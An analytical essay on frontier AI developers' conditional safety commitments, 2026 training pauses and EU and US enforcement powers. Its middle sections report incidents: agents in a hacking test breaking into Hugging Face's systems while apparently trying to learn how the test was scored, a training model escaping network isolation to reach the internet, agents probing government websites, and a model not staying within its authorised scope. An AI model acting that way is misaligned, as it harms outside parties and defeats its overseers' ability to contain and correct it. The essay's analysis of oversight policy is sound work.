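The commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is also when commercial pressure to continue is likely to be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, and in April 2026 it revised the policy to make clear that it might do so, but it doesn't commit to pausing.

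The second commitment is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. A single company that keeps its safety work secret is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. If there are five competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The first two commitments apply only to models above Anthropic's AI research threshold. The February version measured a doubling of progress against the pace of 2018 to 2024, but the July version no longer uses that fixed baseline. Because Anthropic can redefine the threshold, it also controls when its promise to delay applies.

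OpenAI's rules changed in a similar direction. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Its April 2025 framework dropped the low and medium levels and allows the release of a model rated High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

This change was smaller than it sounds, because the old approach also accounted for safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. The new method may well be better, but the word "sufficiently" leaves more to judgement than a fixed rating did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog post that criticised the vague High threshold, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

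The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

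These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly lowering its safeguards to a careless rival's level, but they still allow a large reduction. Suppose two equally capable models would each pose a risk of 1 in 100 per year without safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards remove 99% of that risk and the rival's remove 50%. If OpenAI's safeguards removed only 60%, they would still be more protective than the rival's, but the risk from its model would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250 per year. The framework would allow this only if the change didn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and it doesn't define that word with a number.

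### Whether a conditional promise is still a limit

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that a company which stops alone may leave the public less safe. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.5% to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 1.5%, for a total of 2%. The careful developer then pauses, which removes its whole 0.5%, and the rival gains customers and staff. If the rival's risk rises to 1.8%, the total is still lower than before. If it rises to 2.2%, perhaps because the rival also loses the benefit of the careful developer's safety research, the pause has increased the total.

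The defence therefore depends on how rivals would react, and Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of that. It is also much stronger against long pauses, such as stopping for years to build defences against leading state hackers, than against short ones, such as a delay to fix a monitoring system. If the time horizon of a rival's best model doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% during a two-week pause and eightfold during a one-year pause.

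Critics reply that a limit is useless if a company revises it when it becomes a real constraint. The timing of Anthropic's changes gives them some support. The company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the same month it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold. It had also narrowed its security standard eight days before first having to apply it. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, but the rules it changed were about to become burdensome.

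A strict promise to stop can also distort the assessment that triggers it, because it gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the model is still below the threshold. A milder consequence makes it easier to assess the model honestly. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its AI research threshold fits this argument, since the finding no longer led automatically to a pause. But the announcement also supports the critics, because the extra duties that followed from the finding were mostly monitoring and research.

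On balance, Anthropic's conditional commitments are closer to an offer to competitors than to a cap on risk. They may encourage other companies to show that they are being careful, but they don't stop Anthropic if those companies refuse. A company that wants to be able to revise its rules as it learns from experience could apply any looser rule only to models whose training starts after the change. It could then correct a bad rule without exempting a model that has just reached the limit.

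### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

Anthropic applied its third safety level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed a predefined threshold. No incident had occurred, and without the threshold the company would have had less reason to have the ASL-3 safeguards ready.

It was also a fairly easy case, because the company had planned the safeguards well in advance and could release the model on the day it activated them. The activation shows that a threshold can get a company to prepare, but not that the company would have delayed the release if the safeguards had been late.

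### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first major response of 2026 came after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

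No threshold in the framework had called for this. OpenAI had warned in its description of High cyber capability that a model able to bypass sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the framework treated a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards only as a research topic, without a capability threshold. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

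On 6 August, after a few days of tests on another unreleased model, Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day and said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

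This time a threshold caused the response, even though OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra had crossed it. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that the company forecasts will become Critical. Under the same framework, if a model has already reached that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 version specifies security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote stricter rules as the need arose and continued with the work that met them.

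That may have been a sensible way to apply the framework. If the company already had adequate controls for some experiments, stopping them would have gained little. But the word "halt" had suggested something stronger, and OpenAI decided for itself which controls were adequate. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but does not appear to have published an update in time.

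On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier run remained on hold while the company gathered more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons, and told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. The incident and the threshold explain why OpenAI slowed down, but no published rule set the length of the pause, so the company decided it at its own discretion.

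OpenAI also set a smaller limit with an automatic response. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is more precise than most of the company's rules for whole models, because it specifies a trigger, a deadline and a response. However, an agent that works much faster than a person could do a lot in 30 minutes.

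OpenAI's safety monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work requires. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this, and that Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. A company that bears such costs alone has an interest in rules that apply to everyone.

### Astra's release and a cancelled successor

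On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities.

Here too the predefined threshold seems to have caused the restriction. But OpenAI released the model within four weeks of first suspecting that it was Critical. Whether that was reckless depends on how good the safeguards were, since a threshold need not delay a company that can protect a model quickly. OpenAI both wrote the requirements for Astra and decided that it had met them in those few weeks, so outsiders had little time to check either decision.

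On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI paused because of incidents, not because a model had reached a capability threshold.

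OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI later gave this as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

This was probably the most discretionary of OpenAI's decisions in 2026. The company based it on test results, but had not published a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority. The decision shows that a developer may give up a valuable release even when no attack or public rule forces it to. But without a published limit, nobody outside the company can tell how much the model would have to improve, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently.

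### Proposals for shared limits

In November, OpenAI made some of these responses routine. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company also has its strongest models try to break out of its training systems to test how well they are isolated. The reviews give managers fixed points at which they can stop a model, but managers still have to decide what counts as passing.

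Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. No published threshold appears to have required the delay, so it also looks discretionary.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under their proposal, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor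 what the models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over n tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to saturate, but the score depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from internal code. OpenAI would combine perplexity with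 other tests.

A shared limit would answer the main objection to pausing alone, since competitors would have to stop too. But a company could gain an advantage by measuring its models favourably, so the limit would need a common test and an enforcer. OpenAI's proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open.

### What the law can enforce

The European Commission has the broadest powers over these companies. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed it to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine.

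If a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the same article lets the Commission make them binding. In principle, this could stop a company from dropping a voluntary promise to delay a release when a competitor moves ahead. The Commission would first have to identify the risk and accept the commitment.

American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. But a developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can avoid a fine by weakening its commitments before it would break them.

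New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's signing announcement, the act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version is closer to California's disclosure rules.

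Whether a company has a financial reason to obey depends partly on the size of the fine. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose $77 million by delaying a release for two weeks, a tenth of its revenue for that period. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the delay would cost less than the expected fine if the chance of that fine exceeded about 13%. Even a certain fine of $1 million would cost far less than the delay, so the company would need another reason to wait, such as its reputation or the risk of lawsuits.

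Neither the AI Act nor the RAISE Act sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or names a capability at which training must stop. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets European and Californian requirements, and under that framework OpenAI itself makes the "systemic risk acceptance determination". If its own evaluation of a model raised serious and substantiated concern, the European Commission could demand further safeguards or the model's withdrawal, but it would have to decide case by case how much risk was too much.
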